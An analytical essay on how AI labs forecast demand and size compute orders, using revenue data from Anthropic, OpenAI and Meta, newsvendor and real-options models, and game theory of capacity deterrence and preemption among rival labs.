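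Newer hardware can also run more agents than its computing power suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A lab that ordered chips based on computing power alone may be able to serve many more customers than it planned for. Galabov sees no natural limit to demand, since people can always start more agents. Epoch AI calculated that the build-out could support more agents than the United States has workers, and asked in October whether there would be enough work for all those agents.

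### How far forecasts have missed

Anthropic's early forecasts were much too low. In February 2025 the company expected 2027 revenue of $12 billion, or as much as $34.5 billion in its optimistic case, according to CNA's *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion, nearly the optimistic forecast for all of 2027. The range was also too narrow, which is the more worrying error, because a buyer who had prepared for every outcome within it would still have had too little capacity.

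Extrapolating past growth did better for a while. Early in 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since reaching a $1 billion run-rate, against 3.4-fold for OpenAI's. If both trends continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. Both companies reportedly expected slower growth, and Epoch AI itself called extrapolation aggressive. But by the end of July Anthropic reported a run-rate of $65 billion, and OpenAI had reached only about $50 billion two months later.

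The same method would have failed badly a few months later. In May, Amodei said that Anthropic could grow 80-fold that year, according to a New York Times report cited by Parekh in *AI*. Annualized revenue in the third quarter was about $68 billion, seven or eight times the run-rate at the end of 2025. Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88 per cent in February to 4 per cent in September, according to calculations by the analyst Henry Blodget reported in The Irish Times. Compounded over a year, February's rate would multiply revenue nearly 2,000-fold, and September's by 1.6.

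Forecasts of what other companies will spend have missed by similar amounts. A Barron's analysis published by Mint in August 2026 tracked analysts' estimates of 2027 capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The average estimate had risen by 183 per cent since it was first made, compared with a typical revision of 33 per cent over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion, while the one for Microsoft rose by 78 per cent. Because 2027 had not begun, these figures compare one forecast with another, and the final error could be larger or smaller. Still, a lab that had relied on the first estimates would have expected its biggest competitors to spend about a third of what analysts now expect.

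A lab that forecasts total demand correctly can still misjudge its own share. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) reproduces a Wall Street Journal chart of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share of the two companies' total rose from about 20 per cent in January 2026 to nearly 60 per cent in the weeks after it released GPT-6 in September, and has since dropped to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its customers can switch more easily than most, so spending elsewhere probably moves less. But if OpenAI's share of the wider market swung even half as much, no order placed two years earlier could have matched the changes in demand.

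Model quality seems to explain much of the change in the two companies' growth. Sources told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that OpenAI's slowdown after September came largely from a weak reception for GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter to models that compared badly with its rivals', and expected the new Opus 5.5 to restore growth. Anthropic also mentions seasonal effects. When the companies ordered the capacity in 2024 or 2025, neither could have known which of them would have the better model in October 2026.

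### OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2025 to December 2026

The two companies made opposite bets on these questions and argued about them in public. At the DealBook Summit, Amodei said that some companies were "YOLOing" (from "you only live once"), or gambling everything on a good outcome. He warned that a small error in timing could ruin them. He refused to name anyone, though the remark followed a discussion of OpenAI's spending plans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that he called the choice a "real dilemma" for the industry. At the time, OpenAI expected to finish the year with an annualized revenue run rate above $20 billion, about twice Anthropic's.

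Four months later Amodei's caution looked like a mistake. Anthropic's run-rate had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April 2026, and Claude Code users were hitting their usage limits sooner than they expected. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI sent its investors a memo that same week with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI estimated its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.4. It expected Anthropic to reach three or four gigawatts by the end of 2026 and seven or eight by the end of 2027. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI wrote that in hindsight Anthropic's caution "looks less like discipline" than like underestimating how fast demand would arrive. Kim agreed that OpenAI's bet was "looking prescient".

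OpenAI was right that demand for AI would surge, but much of the new demand went to Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and revenue, according to Freedom Bunker. By May, Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $47 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), while OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February.

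By December OpenAI's plan was the one in doubt. Its revenue run-rate had stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below an implied outlook of around $62 billion. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, which would require an average run-rate more than twice November's. The company says it is still in the very early stages of realising the technology's economic potential, and that its advertising business is growing quickly.

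Anthropic has not been proved right either. It still says in its prospectus that demand exceeds its supply of compute, but it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company also warns that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support, Tom's Hardware reported. If that happens in 2027, Anthropic may face the same criticism that OpenAI faces now.

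Each plan looked right at one date and wrong at another, but neither date is a good test of capacity ordered for later years. Anthropic had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it was short of chips in April 2026 because it had ordered too few in late 2024 or early 2025, when it still expected to earn $12 billion in 2027. That shortage is not evidence about the orders Amodei was defending in December 2025, which were for 2027. OpenAI's flat autumn is likewise a poor guide to whether customers will want the capacity it has ordered for 2029, although it makes that capacity harder to pay for.

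OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, so their figures should be compared with care. In September 2026 investors believed that OpenAI's run-rate was about $70 billion, some $20 billion too high. According to Business Today, they had taken an estimate of $40 billion for August and added the 70 per cent growth that OpenAI reported. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's. Either way, well-informed investors overestimated by 40 per cent the current sales on which a forecast would be based.

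### Reading a rival's gigawatts

A lab trying to forecast its competitors' capacity can start with what they announce, but "gigawatts" in an announcement may refer to anything from running chips to a hope. In April 2026 all of the following figures described OpenAI:

| What OpenAI had | Gigawatts |
| --- | --- |
| Running at the end of 2025 | 1.9 |
| Identified in early April | over 8 |
| Under signed contract at the end of April | 10 |
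| Identified or in prospect in early April | about 22 |
| Planned by 2030 | 30 |

The 22 gigawatts combine the 8 that OpenAI had identified with another 14 that a source described to Kim as within "line of sight". A competitor planning for 2027 should give most weight to the running and contracted capacity, and check how much of the contracted capacity has power and a building. Adding up separate announcements risks counting the same site more than once. Stargate began as a $500 billion venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and Bloomberg reports that the name now covers all of OpenAI's data-centre plans.

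Financing documents are often more informative than announcements. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure, though its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI later traced nearly all of the $50 billion to specific loans. Investors had committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and another $15.2 billion for five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. These sums roughly fit the usual cost of about $44 billion per gigawatt. The loans also give clues to timing. Lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and expect to have paid out $24 billion by summer 2027, so roughly 70 per cent of the chips should have arrived by then.

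OpenAI's figure of 30 gigawatts holds up less well under a similar check. In April it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. At Amodei's rough price of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would pay for 40 to 60 gigawatt-years (one gigawatt-year is one gigawatt for one year). A steady climb from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030 would take about 80. Growth at a constant percentage rate would take only about 51, which is within that range, because most of the capacity would arrive late. But OpenAI would then have only about 6 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and in its memo it told investors to expect a "low-double-digit" number within a year. So OpenAI needed more money, cheaper compute or a slower schedule. By December its commitments had grown to about $750 billion.

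Estimates of rivals' capacity also go out of date quickly. In the week of the memo, Anthropic announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027. By September, Broadcom was telling investors to expect demand from Anthropic of 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). Anthropic also has other suppliers. If the 5 gigawatts for 2027 are in addition to the 3 or 4 that OpenAI expected Anthropic to have by the end of 2026, OpenAI's estimate of 7 or 8 for the end of 2027 was too low. Epoch AI found in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so OpenAI's lead, which it had called "widening", was shrinking proportionally.

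Some rivals' capacity remains uncertain even after the date has passed. OpenAI publishes its total power, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI can only narrow Google DeepMind's capacity to between 1 million and 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between its own lab, its cloud customers and its other products. A competitor forecasting DeepMind's capacity for 2028 therefore starts from a 2025 figure that might be off by a factor of two.

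Labs also announce capacity to influence people. OpenAI wrote its memo for investors when it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had just announced a powerful new model, Mythos. OpenAI's heavy spending had put some buyers off its shares, Axios reported, and OpenAI used the memo to present that spending as an advantage. It also pointed investors to an article by the analyst Ben Thompson suggesting that Anthropic had limited Mythos to a few partners because it lacked compute. Anthropic responded by citing what it called its most significant compute commitment to date. AI labs also often publicise fast-growing revenue run-rates to justify heavy spending, Hindustan Times noted.

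An announcement can affect competitors too. If Anthropic believes that OpenAI will have 30 gigawatts, it may decide that it can't keep up, or it may order more. OpenAI benefits from the first response but not the second. Either way, OpenAI has a reason to quote the largest capacity figure it can defend for itself and a low one for Anthropic.

Readers can judge these announcements by what a company loses by making them and what it would lose by backing out. Alphabet's shares fell 7 per cent the day after it said it might spend as much as $205 billion in 2026, up from a previous maximum of $190 billion, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI made headlines in September 2025, but in December Nvidia's finance chief said the two companies had still not completed a definitive agreement. OpenAI's $600 billion plan was less than half of what it had originally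 promised to spend, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. A competitor that had ordered chips to match the original promise would have prepared for more than twice the spending OpenAI later planned.

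## Choosing how much to order

A forecast gives a range of possible demand, but a lab has to order a single quantity. The middle of the range is the right choice only if a gigawatt too many costs the lab as much as a gigawatt too few, and for most companies those costs differ widely.

### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who has to buy the day's newspapers each morning without knowing how many will sell. Papers left over in the evening are nearly worthless, and a seller who runs out loses sales. Computing capacity is also perishable, because nobody can store an unused hour on a chip and sell it later.

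Suppose each unit of capacity costs a lab *c* a year. The unit brings in *r* if customers use it. Otherwise it brings in its salvage value *s*, such as the rent another company would pay. Assume that *r* > *c* > *s*.

Now suppose the lab has decided to order *Q* units and is considering one more. If demand turns out higher than *Q*, customers use the extra unit and the lab gains *r* − *c*. If it doesn't, the lab loses *c* − *s*. Write *F*(*Q*) for the probability that demand is no more than *Q*. The extra unit raises expected profit as long as

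(1 − *F*(*Q*)) × (*r* − *c*) > *F*(*Q*) × (*c* − *s*).

Each further unit is less likely to find a customer, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows as the order gets bigger. The lab should stop where the two sides are equal. Collecting the *F*(*Q*) terms on one side gives *r* − *c* = *F*(*Q*) × (*r* − *s*), and therefore

*F*(*Q*) = (*r* − *c*) / (*r* − *s*).

The right-hand side is the critical ratio, which is the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of being one unit over. The lab should order up to the level of demand whose cumulative probability equals this ratio. If the ratio is 0.8, it should order enough for the 80th percentile of demand.

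In the stylised figures that Dario Amodei gave Patel, $50 billion of compute spent on serving customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so *r* = 3*c*. If unsold capacity is worth half of what it cost, *s* = 0.5*c* and the critical ratio is 2 / 2.5, or 0.8. The lab should then order enough that it expects to have capacity left over four times out of five, because each missing unit forgoes a profit of 2*c*, four times the 0.5*c* lost on each surplus unit.

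A company with thin margins should do the reverse. If *r* = 1.3*c* and unsold capacity is worth nothing, the ratio is 0.3 / 1.3, or about 0.23, so the company should expect to sell out and turn customers away more than three-quarters of the time.

A company may therefore have ordered correctly even if it often has idle capacity or is always sold out. To show that a lab ordered too much, a critic has to know both the margin and the demand the lab could reasonably have expected.

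### What a longer lead time does to the order

To turn a percentile into a quantity, the lab needs a probability distribution for demand. The lognormal distribution is a common choice for something that grows by multiples. Under it, demand is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. If the natural logarithm of demand one year ahead has a standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of outcomes fall between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median. That proportional spread is close to that of the $20 billion to $50 billion range Amodei gave in December 2025 for Anthropic's revenue a year later, if he meant the range to cover about two-thirds of outcomes.

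If each year brings new surprises unrelated to the last year's, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the lead time, to 0.71 at two years and 0.87 at three. The best order is the median multiplied by *e* to the power *z* times the standard deviation, where *z* is the point at which a standard bell curve reaches the critical ratio (0.84 for a ratio of 0.8, and −0.74 for 0.23). As a multiple of median demand on the delivery date, the order is:

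| Revenue and salvage value | Critical ratio | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r* = 3*c*, *s* = 0.5*c* | 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| *r* = 3*c*, *s* = 0 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| *r* = 2*c*, *s* = 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *r* = 1.3*c*, *s* = 0 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

A longer lead time enlarges the order only when the critical ratio is above a half, which means that a missing unit costs more than a surplus one. It makes high-margin companies order further above median demand and low-margin companies order further below it, so long lead times don't lead to overbuilding in general.

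With a two-year lead time, the high-margin lab in the top row would leave about 41 per cent of its capacity unsold on average, and with three years about 46 per cent. But if it ordered only enough to meet median demand at two years, its expected profit would be about a seventh lower, because it would miss sales in years of very high demand.

These multiples depend heavily on the assumption about surprises. If a lab has misjudged the growth rate, it will be wrong in the same direction every year, and the standard deviation grows in proportion to the lead time. With a three-year lead time, the high-margin lab should then order 3.5 times median demand, and the low-margin company should order a third of median demand.

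The lab also has to forecast its margin. A lab that expects *r* = 3*c* orders 1.8 times the median for delivery in two years. If price cuts reduce *r* to 1.3*c* before then, and other companies' surpluses leave spare capacity worthless, the right order would have been 0.59 times the median. The lab would have three times as much capacity as it should have ordered, even if it predicted demand perfectly. Today's average margin is a poor guide to the future margin. Anthropic earned $0.40 of revenue per dollar of compute in early 2025, which on its own would have implied ordering nothing, but the figure had passed $2 by the middle of 2026.

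Losing a customer can also cost more than one year's profit, especially if the customer moves to a rival and stays there. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs the low-margin company a further *c* in future business. The cost of being a unit short then rises from 0.3*c* to 1.3*c*. This raises the critical ratio to 0.57, so the company should order slightly more than the median. A lab can therefore have reason to order generously even when its current margins are thin. This argument is easy to abuse, however, because nobody can observe the future business that a shortage would have cost.

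### What unsold capacity is worth to a lab

The newsvendor's leftover papers are scrap, but a lab can use unsold chips for research. In Amodei's toy model, where a lab buys $100 billion of compute a year and plans to use half of it to serve customers, demand changes the result as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Demand compared with the plan | Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
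| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 75 | 25 | 75 | −25 |
| Two-thirds | 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| As planned | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One and a half times | 225 | 75 | 25 | 125 |

Amodei concluded that a profit in this business is largely a sign that a lab underestimated demand. Patel asked whether Anthropic's plan to be profitable from 2028 meant that it was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei said no. He argued that a lab that forecast demand exactly would make a profit every year, because the half of its compute that serves customers earns more than enough to pay for the other half. He called forecasting a "hellish demand prediction problem".

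A lab can also lose money because it is training its next model, even if it forecast demand correctly. In another of Amodei's examples, a model costs $1 billion to train, and the next year it brings in $4 billion of revenue and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But in that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the model's successor, so the lab overall loses money. A lab's losses are therefore weak evidence that it has ordered too much capacity for its customers.

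Amodei thinks that in the long run a lab should divide its compute fairly evenly between research and serving customers. A lab that used all its compute for training would have no revenue and couldn't raise money for the next year's compute, and a lab that trained nothing would fall behind and lose its customers. Between these extremes, he expects diminishing returns, because each doubling of research compute adds about the same benefit, and raising research from 50 to 70 per cent of the total multiplies it by only 1.4.

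This gives a rough estimate of the salvage value. Suppose that when the lab spends the planned $50 billion on research, one more dollar of research compute is worth a dollar. With logarithmic returns, one more dollar is worth 67 cents when research spending reaches $75 billion and 50 cents at $100 billion, which is the level if the lab has no customers. An *s* of 0.5*c* is then the worst case, and a moderate surplus is worth more per dollar. The starting value is a guess, though, and a lab that wants to justify a large order can always claim that research is worth more than it costs.

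Nor does research bring in cash in time to pay the landlord.

### When a surplus means bankruptcy

The newsvendor rule maximises average profit, so it treats a loss of $100 billion as exactly twice as bad as a loss of $50 billion. That is reasonable for a company that can survive either loss, but a company that goes bankrupt after its first bad year won't earn the later profits that were supposed to offset it.

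Amodei illustrated this danger to Patel using Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could in principle order $1 trillion a year of compute, starting at the end of 2027. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, no hedge could save the company.

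With revenue of $800 billion, the company would be $200 billion short in the first year. If revenue had grown fivefold a year, it would be $250 billion and the company would be $750 billion short. If the tenfold growth came a year late, the company would be $900 billion short.

The $800 billion case is dangerous because the imagined lab spends all its expected revenue on compute. With *r* = 3*c*, and leaving research aside, it would need only $333 billion of compute to serve $1 trillion of demand, and revenue of $800 billion would cover that. A year's delay would still ruin it, because it would owe $333 billion and have only $100 billion of revenue. Without reserves or new loans, a lab can survive a one-year delay only if its revenue per dollar of compute is at least as large as its annual growth factor. A ratio of three is enough for a lab that expects threefold growth, but not tenfold growth.

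Later events support Amodei on the extreme case. Anthropic's annualised revenue was only about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so an order for $1 trillion a year from the end of 2027 would almost certainly have destroyed the company. But this is weak evidence on whether Anthropic's far smaller actual orders were the right size. Amodei told Patel that those orders would let the company meet demand in strong scenarios, though not if revenue kept growing tenfold, and that things would have to go "pretty badly" before it was in financial trouble.

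Long contracts put more money at risk. Labs usually commit for several years, and over five years Amodei's $1 trillion a year becomes $5 trillion. If demand stays below the order throughout, the lab loses money in all five years. But a long contract can help if demand is only late, because profits in later years can offset the early loss. A lab with *r* = 1.3*c* that has no customers in the first year of a five-year contract and fills its capacity for the other four takes in 5.2*c* and pays 5*c*. It makes a small profit if it can borrow the first year's rent.

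A company can account for the risk of bankruptcy by capping its order at what it could pay for in a bad year. Anthropic reportedly used such a rule, based on the 10th percentile of outcomes. The table applies this rule to the high-margin lab with *r* = 3*c*, assuming that the lab has no reserves or other costs, and that unsold chips go to research and bring in no cash. All orders are expressed as multiples of median demand.

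| Lead time | Newsvendor order | Most it could pay for at the 10th percentile | Resulting order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the cap, a longer lead time reduces the order even though margins are high, because the range of outcomes widens and the lab has to survive worse ones. If the lab could rent out unsold chips for half their cost, the cap at two years would rise to 2.0 and no longer limit the order. An independent lab with the same forecast and margins as a rich competitor should therefore often order less. How much less depends on its reserves and on what its contracts let it do with spare chips.

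### The value of waiting

Unlike the newsvendor, who must buy in the morning or not at all, a lab can often postpone an order and learn more first. Waiting has value when an investment is irreversible, meaning the company can't get its money back if it changes its mind. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel analysed this in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986). Economists call the approach real options, because the right to invest later resembles a financial option.

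*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) uses a simple model with two dates to compare committing now with waiting. A firm that commits now gets the average of all outcomes, good and bad. A firm that waits sees the outcome first and invests only if it is good. If the outcomes become more spread out around the same average, the value of committing now stays the same, but waiting is worth more because the firm gains from the better good outcomes and avoids the worse bad ones. Faster technical progress can also favour waiting, if a firm that commits early captures only part of the later improvement. Tewari, an investor, wrote about companies adopting AI and left out competition. A chip buyer still faces a similar choice, because next year's chips will do more for the same money.

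Construction lags complicate this. In an invented example, a lab can order a site for $40 billion, which it cannot recover. At today's demand, the site would earn $10 billion a year. In a year, the lab will learn whether demand has boomed, raising those earnings to $40 billion a year, or collapsed, reducing them to zero. Both outcomes are equally likely. There is no interest, and the site stops earning on the same date whether the lab orders it now or in a year.

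Waiting saves the lab $40 billion if there is a collapse, and a one-in-two chance of that saving is worth $20 billion. If the site could open as soon as the lab ordered it, waiting would cost only the coming year's $10 billion in earnings, so the lab should wait. But suppose construction takes a year. A site ordered now opens just as the news arrives, and one ordered after the news opens a year later. By waiting, the lab then gives up a year of either boom or collapse, with expected earnings of $20 billion, so waiting has no advantage. If the boom would bring $60 billion a year instead, the lab would give up $30 billion on average and should order at once. Without the construction delay, the size of the boom would not affect the cost of waiting.

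Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in *Investment Lags* (1996) that construction lags can weaken or reverse the usual result that greater uncertainty makes firms delay investment. This happens because a firm that waits for good news will have nothing to sell during the first years of a boom. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified their model so that it could be solved exactly. Uncertainty reduced investment when the lag was short. When the lag was long enough, rising uncertainty first increased investment, then reduced it once uncertainty was very high. Longer lags widened the range of uncertainty over which investment increased.

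The closest model to a data-centre owner's problem is one of an electric utility. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) studies a firm that pays one penalty for each unit of demand it can't meet and another for each unit of capacity it can't use. Each new plant has a fixed cost, so the firm builds in large steps. The paper proves that the firm's next order should depend only on its committed capacity, meaning all capacity running or under construction, because everything under construction will be finished before a new order arrives. In simulations with a one-year construction lag, greater uncertainty made the firm build later but bigger. With an eight-year lag, uncertainty had much less effect, and for plausible values it made the firm build slightly earlier and smaller.

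Earlier but smaller orders don't necessarily add up to more capacity, so this is evidence about timing, not overbuilding. The model also assumes that a plant lasts forever, which is more realistic for a power station than for a chip.

Other work favours caution. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, modelled a project that earns nothing until it is complete, but whose owner can speed up or slow down spending as news arrives. A long construction period gives the owner many chances to stop. Majd and Pindyck found that a firm that invests whenever expected returns exceed costs may greatly overinvest, because it ignores the value of being able to hold back.

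*Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* notes that the delay gives the investor an option to abandon the project before it is finished. That option can also encourage early orders. If the $40 billion site took two years to build and half the money was still unspent when demand collapsed, the lab could cancel and lose only $20 billion. Waiting would then save the lab $10 billion on average but cost it $20 billion in expected earnings.

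A company's options during construction therefore matter as much as how long construction takes. A developer who pays in stages can start early and stop if the news is bad. A lab locked into a five-year contract can't do that, so Bar-Ilan and Strange's argument for early investment is weaker for it. The argument applies best to land, grid connections and power equipment, which have long waits and make up a small share of the cost, and least to chips.

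### Zuckerberg's case for building early

Amodei is cautious because his company has to pay for compute out of AI revenue and whatever it can raise from investors and lenders. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, can also draw on the profits of Facebook and Instagram, and he reached the opposite conclusion. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), held in October, he said that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more. He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready for the most optimistic cases.

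If those cases didn't come about, he said, Meta could use the extra compute to improve its recommendations and advertising, which were short of compute and could profitably use much more. It could also sell capacity to outside companies, which were asking for it almost every week. In the very worst case, Meta would have built a couple of years too early. It would then take some loss and depreciation, slow construction and grow into the capacity it had. He added that Meta had repeatedly built for what it considered an aggressive forecast and had still run short.

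In the newsvendor model's terms, Zuckerberg was claiming a very high salvage value, *s*. If *r* = 3*c* and unsold AI capacity is worth 0.9*c* in the advertising business, the critical ratio is 0.95. At a two-year lead time, the best order is 3.3 times median demand, compared with 1.8 times when *s* is half of *c*. Under this rule, a company that loses little on a surplus should build for the most optimistic cases.

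Meta could also afford to buy too early. If it bought $50 billion of chips two years before it needed them, they would lose about 41 per cent of their value, or $20 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how fast chips improve. Meta made about that much operating profit ($20.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2025, whereas the same loss would have been about twice Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of that year.

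Meta's shares fell sharply because investors doubted that the spending would pay off, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Gizmodo's *Zuck Acknowledges Meta Might Not Use AI Investments for New AI* (2025) questioned the fallback, asking whether billions of dollars of data centres would be overkill if they only sped up Facebook and Instagram.

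Gizmodo's question identifies the weak point in the argument. The first spare chips may improve advertising a great deal, but what matters is the salvage value of the last ones, and Zuckerberg gave no estimate of how much compute advertising could absorb. Meta's results since then don't settle the question. Meta (2026) reported that revenue grew by 26 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same rate as a year earlier, while quarterly capital spending rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. Much of that spending went on training models and on capacity that was not yet running, and advertising might have slowed without it. But there is no sign so far that a large increase in compute made the core business grow faster.

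Zuckerberg's other fallback, selling capacity, looked better than he had claimed. In July 2026, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he said that companies were offering significantly more for Meta's compute than Meta had paid for it. If *s* is greater than *c*, a surplus unit makes a profit and the newsvendor rule sets no upper limit on the order. But these offers came during a shortage. If Meta ends up with a surplus because demand for AI is lower than everyone expected, its potential tenants will have spare chips too. A lab should use the salvage value it expects in the scenarios where it has capacity left over, and in many of those scenarios rents will be low.

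Meta's executives were less confident in private than Zuckerberg sounded on the call. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), he recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion without seeing the models its new AI team was building. Alexandr Wang, who leads that team, said it was "not clear at all" that the effort would work, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", as Witman (2026) reported in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Her warning is hard to reconcile with a worst case of some loss and depreciation.

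In October 2026 Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it called its first frontier model, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used its Muse agent in the first six weeks. Meta has held back a global launch partly because Muse needs so much computing power, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). Meta therefore has a use for the capacity for now, but that doesn't show that the bet was a good one when Zuckerberg made it.

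Even Meta now has to think about how much it can afford. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.1 billion more than its business brought in. It still had $82 billion in cash and securities, so it was not close to bankruptcy. It has created a new class of non-voting shares that it can use to raise money.

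Meta can put off more of its spending for later years than Zuckerberg's phrase about front-loading suggests. Li told analysts in July 2026 that Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027, and that she was confident it could use that capacity in those years. For 2028 and beyond, Meta is building data centres and networks now and will decide later how many servers to put in them. If demand is lower than expected, Meta will have spare buildings but will not yet have bought the chips.

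## Allowing for rivals who are ordering too

The newsvendor rule takes a lab's demand as given. But that demand depends partly on how much capacity the lab's rivals have, and their orders depend partly on what they expect the lab to order. Orders that make sense for each lab can therefore add up to too much capacity overall. A lab may build to discourage a rival or get ahead of one. Labs may spend mainly to take customers from each other, and buyers may order more than they want because suppliers are rationing chips. But competition can also make firms wait, or build less than their customers would like.

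### Building to discourage a rival

The economists Michael Spence (1977) and Avinash Dixit (1980) argued that a firm may build extra capacity to make a rival build less. The extra capacity has to be irreversible, so that the rival knows the firm will keep using it. The rival then expects lower prices and does best to order less. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) sets out this logic and then criticises it.

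In an invented example, two labs sell the same service. Each gigawatt earns 12 − *Q* billion dollars a year after costs, where *Q* is the number of gigawatts the two labs have in total. A lab that expects the other to order 4 gigawatts earns *x*(8 − *x*) billion dollars a year from ordering *x*, which is largest when *x* is 4. So if they order at the same time, both order 4. But if one lab orders first and the other can see the order, the first lab does best by ordering 6, because the other's best reply is then 3.

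| | First lab's order (GW) | Second lab's order (GW) | First lab's annual profit | Second lab's annual profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both order at once | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| First lab orders early, in public | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| First lab orders early, in secret | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Both try to discourage the other | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Successful deterrence raises total capacity from 8 gigawatts to 9 and cuts the labs' joint profit from $32 billion to $27 billion.

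A long lead time helps a lab that commits early and in public, because a rival that wants to respond can't have capacity ready for years. But it also makes deterrence more likely to fail, because labs negotiate their orders in private and a rival may have signed its own contracts before it hears of the first lab's. The first lab then earns less than if it had not tried to deter the rival.

Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reported that OpenAI advertised its lead over Anthropic in its April memo. OpenAI wrote the memo for investors, so it may not have been trying to deter Anthropic. If it was, it failed, since Anthropic went on to order far more computing capacity.

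Novy-Marx gives a reason to expect that building extra capacity to hold back a rival will fail. In the models of Spence and Dixit, demand never grows and equipment never wears out, so the competition ends once both firms have built. If demand grows or equipment depreciates, the firms have to keep building. A smaller firm that gave way now could expect the same pressure later, so it builds more than its short-run profit would justify. The leader then gains nothing from its extra capacity. In the equilibrium that is best for both firms, each builds about what it would have built if they had ordered at once. The model has other equilibria, including one in which the firms build until they have competed away their profits, so it doesn't rule out large orders.

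The AI market is close to the opposite of the one deterrence requires, because demand has multiplied from year to year and a chip loses about a quarter of its value in its first year. The theory fits land and grid connections better, since they last for decades. Lead times also make deterrence somewhat more plausible than it is in Novy-Marx's model, where firms can add capacity instantly. A lab that has to wait two years for chips may lose customers in the meantime, even if it later catches up. Novy-Marx also accepts that moving early can be worthwhile for other reasons, such as when customers prefer the service that most other people use.

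### Getting in first

Preemption means investing early to secure a scarce input or position before a rival does. Suppose two labs want the last grid connection in a region, which neither can use before 2032. It will be worth $10 billion then, and holding it until then costs $2 billion a year in deposits, land and interest. A lab with no rival would take the connection in 2032 and gain $10 billion. But a lab that expects its rival to take it in 2032 will take it in 2031, and the same reasoning pushes the date back to 2027, when five years of holding costs equal the $10 billion gain.

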